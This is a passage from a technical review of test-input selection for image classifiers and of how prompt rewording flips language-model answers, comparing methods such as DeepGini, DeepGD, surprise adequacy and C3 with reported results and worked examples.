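The results are more informative about PRIMA and dropout, because the genetic algorithm did not use flips to build the images. PRIMA found about twice as many failures as DeepGini when the pool included images that the model classified correctly but with low confidence. Hu and colleagues suggest that many of these images keep their predicted class under PRIMA's changes, even though they are close to the boundary. Selecting inputs by flips may therefore help avoid wasting labels on correct predictions.

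PRIMA and dropout did worse than random selection at finding confident errors. PRIMA found 7 percent, dropout 1 percent, and a random sample of the same size 9 percent. This is also evidence against the idea that confident errors sit in small pockets that random changes easily escape. The algorithm built each error from an ordinary image, which the network usually classified correctly, and on most collections it could change each pixel only slightly. A correctly classified image was therefore usually close by, yet PRIMA still ranked most of the errors low. Either its random changes seldom reached the correct region, or its ranker gave little weight to the flips when they did.

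Adding confident errors to a test set doesn't change how the other failures are ranked. A digit-recognition network misclassified 113 of 10,000 ordinary images, and DeepGini found about 107 of those errors with 1,000 images labeled, for a score of 0.95. After Hu and colleagues added 1,000 confident errors, the score fell to 0.11, which is the score DeepGini would get if it found the same 107 failures and none of the new ones.

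This matters more when the pool contains more confident errors. In a visual question answering study by Rosenfeld and colleagues, about 40 percent of one model's errors were among its stable answers, so there can be many confident errors even when nobody has deliberately constructed them.

The most reliable remedy is to use some of the labels on random inputs from outside the boundary region. This is an inefficient way to find rare failures, since if 2.5 percent of the skin classifier's confident predictions are wrong, labeling 40 of them at random will reveal about one error. But it can show whether there is a serious problem. If none of the 40 predictions is wrong, the error rate among confident predictions is probably below about 7 percent.

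A tester with labelled examples of confident errors can also train a ranker to recognise similar ones, as PRIMA did for models trained on partly wrong labels. Hu and colleagues recommend combining the class probabilities with features of the input. One simple way is to average each photograph's probabilities with those of its neighbours.

### Faults that pixel changes cannot reveal

A flip can reveal a fault only if the change affects the feature that misleads the model. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) changed the content of images rather than individual pixels. They used a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers into a new image of a chosen class. Adjusting the network's early layers changes the shape, position, texture or colour of the objects in the image.

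Dunn and colleagues then trained classifiers with planted faults. Such a classifier might tell castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy or clear. They report that their method found the planted faults, as well as new faults in leading image classifiers, and that existing methods found neither.

In the castle example, pixel noise never turns a cloudy sky into a clear one, so the prediction stays the same and the classifier seems stable. Likewise, if dark hair across a lesion misleads the skin classifier, darkening the photograph or shifting it by a few pixels leaves the hair in place. Editing out the hair would be a much better test. A hospital that suspects a particular fault should therefore choose a change that targets it.

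Larger changes are more likely to alter an image's true class, though. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people judged that about 80 percent of the generated images still belonged to the intended class. For the rest, a changed prediction could be correct. The method also produces new images, so it can show what to look for in the hospital's pool but can't select photographs from it. Small pixel changes remain useful for finding predictions that depend on fine detail.

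### Many failures from one fault

Even a selection full of failures may reveal little about the model. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) compare two selections of ten inputs, one with seven failures, several of them nearly identical, and another with four failures, each with a different cause. They argue that the second is more useful because it reveals more faults. If the hospital's dermatologists check forty photographs that the skin classifier got wrong because of dark hair, the developers will learn very little from the last thirty or so.

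Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization, a method from 2020, is designed to avoid this by spreading the budget along the decision boundary. It groups inputs by their two most likely classes, in order, so a photograph ranked "benign" then "malignant" goes into a different group from one ranked "malignant" then "benign". It then selects the same number of inputs from each group, choosing those whose top two probabilities have a ratio closest to 1.

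With three classes there are six groups, so a budget of 200 labels covers each one well. With ten classes there are 90 groups, and with 100 classes there are 9,900. Hu and colleagues explain that a budget of 1,000 labels can't cover 9,900 groups, so the selection becomes close to random. On one network with 100 classes, the method scored 0.15, compared with 0.63 for DeepGini and 0.14 for random selection. On a digit network it scored 0.91, close to DeepGini's 0.95.

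The method finds slightly fewer failures, and it doesn't seem to make up for this by finding more faults. In the 22 classification settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, its selections contained failures from an average of 6.3 groups, compared with 6.9 for DeepGini and 2.7 for random selection.

DeepGD scores whole sets of images instead of one image at a time. It searches for a set with a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity, a measure of how much its images differ. VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, first converts each image into a list of features. The diversity of a set is the squared volume of the shape that these lists span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shape is a square with an area of 1, so the diversity is 1. For the more similar features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the area is only 0.1, so the diversity is 0.01.

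A genetic algorithm begins with 700 random sets, then recombines and alters them over 300 generations. DeepGD then chooses the set that best balances uncertainty and diversity.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six combinations of network and image dataset. They grouped similar failures into faults, which gave 85 to 187 faults per network. The table shows the average share of faults found, out of the maximum possible within the budget.

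| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Top probability | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |

DeepGD came first or tied for first on every network and at every budget, but its average lead over top probability was only 2 to 3 points, or about three more faults with 100 labels. Repeated failures are therefore a smaller problem for confidence scores than the example of ten inputs suggests. Top probability does not select for variety, but with 100 labels it still found nearly four times as many faults as random selection.

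DeepGD's small lead may also be partly an artefact of how Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped failures into faults. They used VGG-16 features, and DeepGD selects images that differ in those same features. Its selections are therefore likely to cover more of the groups, whether or not the groups have different causes.

Their retraining experiment avoids this circularity. They retrained each network with 300 selected images and measured its accuracy on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the test images. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 points with DeepGD and by 7.1 to 7.5 points with the three methods they compared it with. This suggests that variety has some value, at least for networks with a lot of room to improve. Two of the six networks were digit classifiers with less than 88 percent accuracy, and the researchers had deliberately left some networks slightly undertrained.

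### The case against variety

In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the team that developed mMutant) think that testers copied the pursuit of variety from ordinary software testing without good reason. Varied tests make sense for a large program, which can hide many kinds of bug in many places. But a classifier performs a few simple mathematical operations and has one well-defined way to fail, which is to predict the wrong class. Wang and colleagues therefore think testers should look directly for inputs likely to cause wrong predictions.

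To test this view, they altered labelled images over five rounds. In each round, they scored the altered copies of each image and used the most promising one as the starting point for the next round. One network classified small photographs into 100 classes with 68 percent accuracy. After one round of changes such as rotation and blur, its accuracy fell to 3.1 percent when they chose copies by the margin, 4.8 percent when they chose by the final outputs, and 7.3 percent when they chose by how strongly the network's internal outputs reacted. With only tiny pixel changes, scores based on gradients were almost ten times as effective as the diversity scores after three rounds.

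This is good evidence for using the margin to find failures, but not against DeepGD. The experiment measured failures but not faults. It also compared altered copies of the same image, so a tester never had to decide whether to check a second photograph that resembles the first. The main diversity scores measured how far an altered copy moved the network's outputs, whereas DeepGD measures how much the selected images differ from one another. Wang and colleagues accept that variety matters for fairness, since tests drawn from one subgroup can hide poor performance on another.

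Much of the disagreement is about what the labels are for. If the hospital wants to correct wrong diagnoses, every failure matters, even when forty patients' photographs were misread in the same way. But for developers who want to repair the classifier, a few examples of each fault are more useful than forty examples of one.

### Shifted data and other aims

A classifier's inputs often change after training, for example when a hospital buys new cameras or starts treating a different group of patients. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest test of selection under such shifts. It covers 15 metrics, 30 settings and budgets of 50 to 200, or 1,640 combinations in all, using digits, film reviews, Android apps and road images. None of the metrics counts flips, so the study provides only indirect evidence about boundary selection, through related measures such as DeepGini.

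Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of shift: corruption such as blur, deliberate attacks, the passage of time, data from a different source, and a change in how common each class is. The table shows how many failures testers found in one digit network, averaged over the four budgets, which have a mean of 125 labels.

| Pool | Model's accuracy | Random | DeepGini | Distance-based surprise adequacy |
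|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 98.7% | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 |
| Different class proportions | 99.0% | 1.8 | 46.8 | 55.3 |
| Half from another source | 92.8% | 9.5 | 69.0 | 119.8 |
| Half corrupted | 92.1% | 14.3 | 76.8 | 115.0 |
| Half attacked | 50.1% | 61.3 | 118.3 | 125.0 |

DeepGini found more failures than random selection on all five pools, but its advantage fell from about fifty times as many to less than twice as many, mainly because random selection finds many failures when a model is often wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the order of the metrics hardly depends on the kind of shift. That may not hold for every attack, since Li and colleagues found that ranking by margin did no better than chance on several pools where half the inputs had been attacked.

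Zhang and colleagues recommend surprise adequacy, which was in the top statistical group for finding failures in 21 of their 22 classification settings. On film reviews classified by a linear model, 123 of every 125 reviews it selected were failures, which looks almost too good, compared with about 69 for DeepGini. But surprise adequacy did worse than DeepGini in the studies by Hu, by Aghababaeyan, and by Weiss and Tonella. Such a large disagreement probably comes from a difference in implementation, so a tester should try the method on old labelled data before relying on it.

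It also tended to find the same faults repeatedly. On the half-attacked digits, all 125 inputs it selected were failures, but they fell into only about 7 groups. Random selection found half as many failures, spread across about 11 groups. In a further test on film reviews, with selection budgets of 500 to 1,000, surprise adequacy found 610 failures on average and random selection found 109, yet both sets fell into about 3 groups.

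A metric called distribution-aware test selection did much better at finding groups in that test, with 193 failures in about 17 groups. It uses DeepGini for inputs that resemble the training data and samples unfamiliar inputs at random. Some of the group counts in the study are unreliable, which weakens the case for this compromise. For one malware classifier, the study reports that random selection found an average of 0.25 failures and 4.25 groups, which is impossible because every group contains at least one failure. Two film-review settings also have identical group counts for all 15 metrics.

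Selecting likely failures had no clear advantage for retraining. The best metric on average across the classification settings selects inputs to cover many ranges of neuron activity. It improved accuracy by 4.37 points, compared with 3.59 for DeepGini and about 4 for random selection. Much of each average comes from the attacked digits, where even random selection gained 38 points.

Hu and colleagues got a different result with a budget of 10 percent. On ordinary images, DeepGini's selections improved accuracy by 4.0 points on average, dropout's by 3.9, PRIMA's by 1.7 and random selection by 1.6. So a method that uses flips, such as PRIMA, can find several times as many failures as random sampling and still be hardly any better for retraining. When the pool also contained doubtful-looking correct images, 55 of 80 retrained models became less accurate. Hu and colleagues advise checking whether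 new data differ from the training data before retraining on them.

### Correcting a biased accuracy estimate

Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs are near the decision boundary. The skin classifier gets 80 of those and 20 of the other 800 wrong, so its overall failure rate is 10 percent. The hospital randomly picks 80 photographs from near the boundary and 20 from the rest to check. On average, it will find 32 failures near the boundary and 0.5 among the rest. Dividing 32.5 failures by 100 labels gives an estimated failure rate of 32.5 percent, more than three times the true rate.

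Weighting each group by its share of the pool corrects the estimate:

(200/1,000) × 40% + (800/1,000) × 2.5% = 8% + 2% = 10%

The correction works because the hospital sampled both groups at random and knows their sizes. If it had checked only photographs near the boundary, the first term would still be 8 percent, but the second would be unknown. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 8 percent, if the other 800 predictions were all correct, to 88 percent, if they were all wrong, and weighting could not narrow that range without labels from the second group.

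The table compares several ways to spend 100 labels. The last column is the standard error of the weighted estimate, in percentage points.

| Near the boundary | Elsewhere | Failures found on average | Failure rate without weighting | Standard error with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole pool | (about 20 and 80) | 10 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 21 | 21% | 2.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 33 | 33% | 2.9 |
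| 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% | cannot be estimated |

In this example, finding failures and estimating accuracy conflict little. The even split finds twice as many failures as a random sample and gives a more precise estimate. The 80/20 split finds three times as many failures as a random sample and is about as precise.

With only 20 labels in the larger group, however, each labeled photograph there represents 40, so one failure raises the estimate by 4 points. About 60 percent of the time, the 20 labeled photographs will include no failures, and the hospital will estimate that the group has none when it has 20. Larger differences in sampling rates make this worse, which may be why the RHC estimates in the study of code models by Asgari and colleagues were off by 10 to 14 points even after weighting.

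A reasonable sampling method can look useless if the accuracy estimate leaves out the weights that correct for uneven sampling. Zhang and colleagues calculate accuracy directly from the selected inputs and describe no weighting. Their DeepEST estimates of classifier accuracy were off by an average of 22.7 points. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, DeepEST with the margin as its risk score was off by 5 to 9 points. The models and data were different, but at least part of the larger error probably comes from not correcting for DeepEST's deliberate oversampling of likely failures.

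## What do flips under rewording say about the errors of language models?

Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to read referral letters and decide whether each patient needs an urgent appointment. The prompt, the text given to the model, consists of an instruction and the letter. A tester can reword the prompt to see whether the answer flips, much as they can darken a photograph, but a flip caused by rewording is harder to interpret.

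One reason is that answers can vary without any rewording. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "urgent" on one run and "routine" on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and lowering it to zero removes most of the variation. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) repeated a labelling task at temperature zero months later, and three unchanged models gave the same labels 97.2 to 99.4 percent of the time.

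Rewording can also change the question. "Refer unless the lesion is under 6 mm" and "refer only if the lesion is over 6 mm" look like paraphrases but give different answers for a lesion of exactly 6 mm.

Free text has no fixed set of classes, either, so the tester needs a rule for which answers count as the same. For example, "apply a steroid cream" and "use topical hydrocortisone" may be the same advice. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, used a small language model to identify equivalent answers. Its mistakes could create false flips or hide real ones. Semantic entropy also relies on grouping equivalent answers. It is the entropy of the shares of runs in each group. If 7 of 10 runs give one answer, 2 give another and 1 gives a third, the semantic entropy is 0.80, and if all ten agree it is 0.

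### Separating rewording from chance

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) defines a flip as a change in the most common answer over repeated runs. To show why repetition matters, the table gives the chance that a tester sees a flip for three invented referral letters, depending on the number of runs per wording.

| Letter | "Urgent", original wording | "Urgent", reworded | 1 run of each | 9 runs of each | 25 runs of each |
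|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 70% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| D | 95% | 20% | 77% | 98% | almost 100% |
| E | 95% | 60% | 41% | 27% | 15% |

Rewording has no effect on letter C, yet a single run of the original wording and a single run of the reworded version give different answers 42 percent of the time. Letter E flips at nearly the same rate, but rewording does change its answers a lot. The tester can tell the two letters apart by also comparing two runs of the original wording. Those runs differ 42 percent of the time for C and 9.5 percent for E, so rewording adds nothing for C and about 32 percentage points for E.

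The definition also misses a large change in letter E. "Urgent" is still the most common answer after rewording, so with enough runs there is no flip, even though its share of the answers falls from 95 to 60 percent. Comparing the shares would detect this change.

Running a letter and its 20 rewordings nine times each takes 189 runs and costs about 20 cents at the GPT-5.2 price used earlier. That is more than twice the price of an 8.3-cent label but far less than the $5 for a dermatologist's label.

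### How often does rewording change an answer?

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight standard tests in ways that should not affect the answers. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Each figure uses the most harmful change of its kind on each test, so typical losses are smaller.

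| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos harmed every model in the table more than paraphrases did. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by making them more standard. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

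A small loss of accuracy can hide many flips, because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models without randomness and compared their answers to each original question with the majority result over several paraphrases. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems was 79.2 percent by both measures, but about 10 percent of the individual results had changed, half in each direction.

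Disagreement within a set of paraphrases is even more common. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, up to 47 percent of the sets contained conflicting results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15 to 30 percent of multiple-choice questions received at least two different answers across the original wording and five paraphrases.

Some of those flips may occur because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases with two language models, and people then agreed that 92 to 98 percent of a sample asked exactly the same thing as the originals. But GPT-4.1's majority result changed on only about 3 percent of school maths problems, so even a few bad paraphrases could noticeably affect that figure.

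### How strong is a change to a prompt?

With images, a tester can set the size of a change by choosing the noise level. Text has no equivalent setting, because replacing most of the words may leave the meaning intact, while deleting "not" reverses it.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate changes from 0 to 3 by how much they should affect the answer. A change of strength 0 preserves the meaning or is too small to interfere with the reasoning, while one of strength 3 clearly shifts support from one of the listed answers to another. A language model's ratings correlated closely with a person's (0.89 for changes to the question). The distance between numerical representations of the original and changed texts, a common measure of similarity, barely correlated with the person's ratings (−0.10). So a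 high similarity score on this measure doesn't show that a rewording is small.

Le and colleagues then plotted the flip rate at each strength for four small models on four sets of 230 questions. Stronger changes generally caused more flips, as expected. For Llama 3 8B on school science questions, the flip rate rose from about 16 percent at strength 0 to about 84 percent at strength 3. Across all models and question sets, the rate at strength 0 was often above 20 percent.

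Only the flips at strength 0 resemble those caused by slightly darkening a photograph. At strength 3 the model should change its answer, so counting flips at both strengths together would make a model look unreliable when it had read the question correctly. The comparison also uses one answer before the change and one after, so it would count any run-to-run variation as an effect of the change.

### Do flips mark borderline cases?

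Language models can have something like a decision boundary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a person earns more than $50,000, for 1,920 combinations of age and education. Across 50 versions of the prompt, the predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, even at temperature 1.

Rhodes tested borderline cases in a less clear-cut task. Four models labelled conditions taken from rules as either checkable by a program or needing judgement. For example, a program can easily check "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement. Conditions the models disagreed on counted as borderline, and those they all agreed on served as clear controls. The table gives the share of conditions for which a model changed its label when the wording changed. A language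 model wrote the paraphrases, and the templates were fixed, neutral phrases placed around the condition.

| Model | Paraphrase, borderline | Paraphrase, clear | Template, borderline | Template, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Opus flipped more often on borderline conditions than on clear ones with both kinds of rewording. GPT-4o showed this pattern mainly with templates, and Sonnet mainly with paraphrases. Llama showed little difference between borderline and clear conditions with paraphrases, and it flipped more often on the clear ones with templates. The control groups had only 48 and 60 conditions, so small differences mean little. Still, a tester who used only one kind of rewording would have missed the pattern in some models.

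The gaps for Opus and GPT-4o are too large for run-to-run variation to explain, given how well their labels reproduced. But "borderline" here means that models disagree, which is different from being wrong. It also means that a tester with access to four models can find such cases by running each model once, without rewording.

### Can a model predict its own flips?

Asking the model whether a change would alter its answer would take one run instead of dozens. Zeng and colleagues tested this approach. They ran the original and changed prompts several times to see whether the most common answer changed, and asked the same model in a separate conversation to predict the result.

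Raw accuracy is misleading for flip prediction. If a model flips on only 5 percent of prompts, always predicting "no flip" is right 95 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on how often the model flips. A result of 0 means the predictions are no better than that rule's. The best of 18 models scored only 0.147 across nine tasks, which included predicting flips, flip rates and accuracy.

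In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini in all 10. Both had predicted that their answers would not change.

Training made three open models better at predicting flips, but apparently not by giving them special knowledge of themselves. On one task, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's flips better than a trained Llama model did.

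Mayne and colleagues tested the same ability by asking models to edit an input so that their own prediction would flip. On the income task, 97 percent of the edits flipped the prediction when the models could change as much as they liked, but only 36 percent did when the instructions asked for the smallest sufficient edit. The models usually changed too little to flip it. A tester therefore still has to run the changed prompt to find out whether the prediction flips.

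### When the answer should have changed

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for cases where a model's answer should have flipped but didn't. They changed a decisive word in each of 50 programming problems, such as "maximum" to "minimum", so that the old solution should no longer be right. They then ran the programs that models wrote for the changed problems on the original problems' tests. A program that passed had solved the old problem instead of the new one.

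After the edit, only 54 percent of the programs failed the old tests, as a correctly adapted program should. The share that adapted correctly is probably lower, because some of these programs might have been wrong for both versions of the problem. Even with most of the problem's text deleted, about 85 percent of programs still passed.

The function's name explains part of this. The prompts gave the function a descriptive name, which often revealed the original problem. Replacing it with a neutral name made models respond to the edits more often, and the median pass rate on the old tests fell from 46 to 34 percent. Versions of the models designed for longer reasoning were no more sensitive to the edits.

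These missing flips reveal a fault, but they don't show that the original answer was wrong. A model that repeats a familiar solution still gets the familiar problem right. In the hospital, a tester could change "growing for three months" to "unchanged for ten years" in an urgent referral. If the model still answered "urgent" and nothing else in the letter justified it, the model might be ignoring the lesion's history. The original patient may well have needed an urgent appointment, but other letters in which the history matters would be worth checking.

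### Are answers that flip more often wrong?

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 22 percent of GPT-4.1's wrong results flipped under paraphrasing, compared with 1.9 percent of its right ones. These rates follow from figures that Faghih and colleagues report, which compare the result on the original wording with the majority result over the paraphrases. Let x be the percentage of problems that went from wrong to right, and y the percentage that went from right to wrong. Results changed on 3.09 percent of problems, so x + y = 3.09, and accuracy fell by 0.41 points, so x − y = −0.41. This gives x = 1.34 and y = 1.75. GPT-4.1 got 6.0 percent of the original problems wrong, so the two rates are 1.34/6.0 and 1.75/94.0.

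| Model | Wrong on original wording | Flip rate, wrong | Flip rate, right | Share of flips that were wrong originally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 22% | 1.9% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 17% | 2.0% | 36% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 9.2% | 30% | 3.2% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.1% | 32% | 6.9% | 45% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 37.3% | 21% | 16% | 43% |

Wrong results flipped more often than correct ones for all 13 models, from 1.3 times as often for the weakest model to 12 times as often for GPT-4.1. If a tester checked only the problems on which GPT-4.1 flipped, about 43 percent would be failures, compared with 6 percent in a random sample. But the tester would miss 78 percent of GPT-4.1's failures, because those results did not flip.

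These calculations count only changes between right and wrong. A tester without labels would also count changes from one wrong answer to another, so wrong answers would look less stable than they do in the table. The omission matters most when a model is usually wrong. Llama-3 8B solved only 30 percent of the harder maths problems, where the same calculation gives a flip rate of 26 percent for right results and 6 percent for wrong ones. Many of its wrong answers may have changed to other wrong answers.

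Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the answers themselves. They tested 16 models on six collections and measured how well several scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Two of the scores measure agreement between answers, one across repeated runs of the same prompt and the other across paraphrases of it. Their own score, C3, compares answers to the original prompt with answers to the same prompt with a neutral sentence added before it. For example, a remark about tourists visiting a castle might come before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The table gives each score's AUROC, which would be 0.5 for random scores.

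| Collection | Stated confidence | Repeated runs | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Simple maths | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| School statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Long factual answers | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual answers | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

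Unstable answers were more often wrong in every collection, including the short factual questions, which most models usually got wrong. But in all six collections, paraphrasing the prompt ranked the answers slightly less well than repeating it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the meaning. Whatever the cause, a tester gains nothing from paraphrasing if repeating the original prompt works better.

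C3 did best throughout, which suggests that some changes to the prompt do add information. But it needs 30 runs of the original prompt and 30 with added sentences, while the repeated-runs score needs only the original prompt. Its lead is slightly puzzling because C3 measures the difference between two distributions of answers, so an answer that varies equally in both, like the one for letter C, should in theory look perfectly consistent. The advantage may depend partly on how Wu and colleagues estimate that difference from a limited number of runs.

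The comparison leaves out semantic entropy and scores based on the probabilities of the words in an answer. The second omission is important because these probabilities come from a single run and are the nearest equivalent of a margin. Many commercial models do not provide them, but it is unknown whether C3 would beat the scores where they are available.

Errors that a model makes consistently remain a problem for all these methods. On school statistics, no score was much better than chance, and Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions that models consistently got wrong. Rhodes had a model extract facts from records five times each and scored conditions by how consistent the results were. These scores did not separate conditions that a program could check from those that needed judgement, with an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48. Only 20 conditions reached this test, so it is weak evidence on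 its own, but 5 of the 7 that needed judgement produced perfectly consistent results.

### From a sensitive model to a list of prompts

A tester cannot tell which answers to check from a model's overall sensitivity to rewording. Romanou and colleagues measure this sensitivity by splitting the variation in whether answers are right into a part due to the question and a part due to the wording. Wording accounted for about half of the variation for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, so the part due to wording also includes run-to-run variation.

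Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and wording accounts for a quarter of the variation in correctness. This could happen if the model is right on half of the wordings for 16 percent of the questions, always right on 72 percent and always wrong on 12 percent. Half of the answers to the unstable questions would be wrong, compared with one in seven answers to the other questions, but the unstable questions would account for only 40 percent of the errors. The overall figure of a quarter doesn't show how the model does on any individual question, so a tester has to measure each one.

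Recent work on choosing which language model outputs to label mostly aims to estimate a model's overall performance. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) chooses labels that help estimate overall error, and reduces the computing needed to choose them. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a smaller model to guide the choice, and in one test needed 144 labels to estimate accuracy as precisely as 200 random ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) does rank inputs for testing, but by variety, repeatedly picking the input least like those already tested. None of these papers ranks prompts by flips under rewording and counts the failures that people then find.

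The hospital could run such a trial on old referral letters with known outcomes. It should compare rewording with an equal number of repeated runs, since each run costs about the same with either method. Rewording also requires a person or another model to write the new versions and check that the question is still the same. Based on the evidence from Wu and colleagues, repeating the prompt is the better first choice, and adding neutral context is more promising than paraphrasing.
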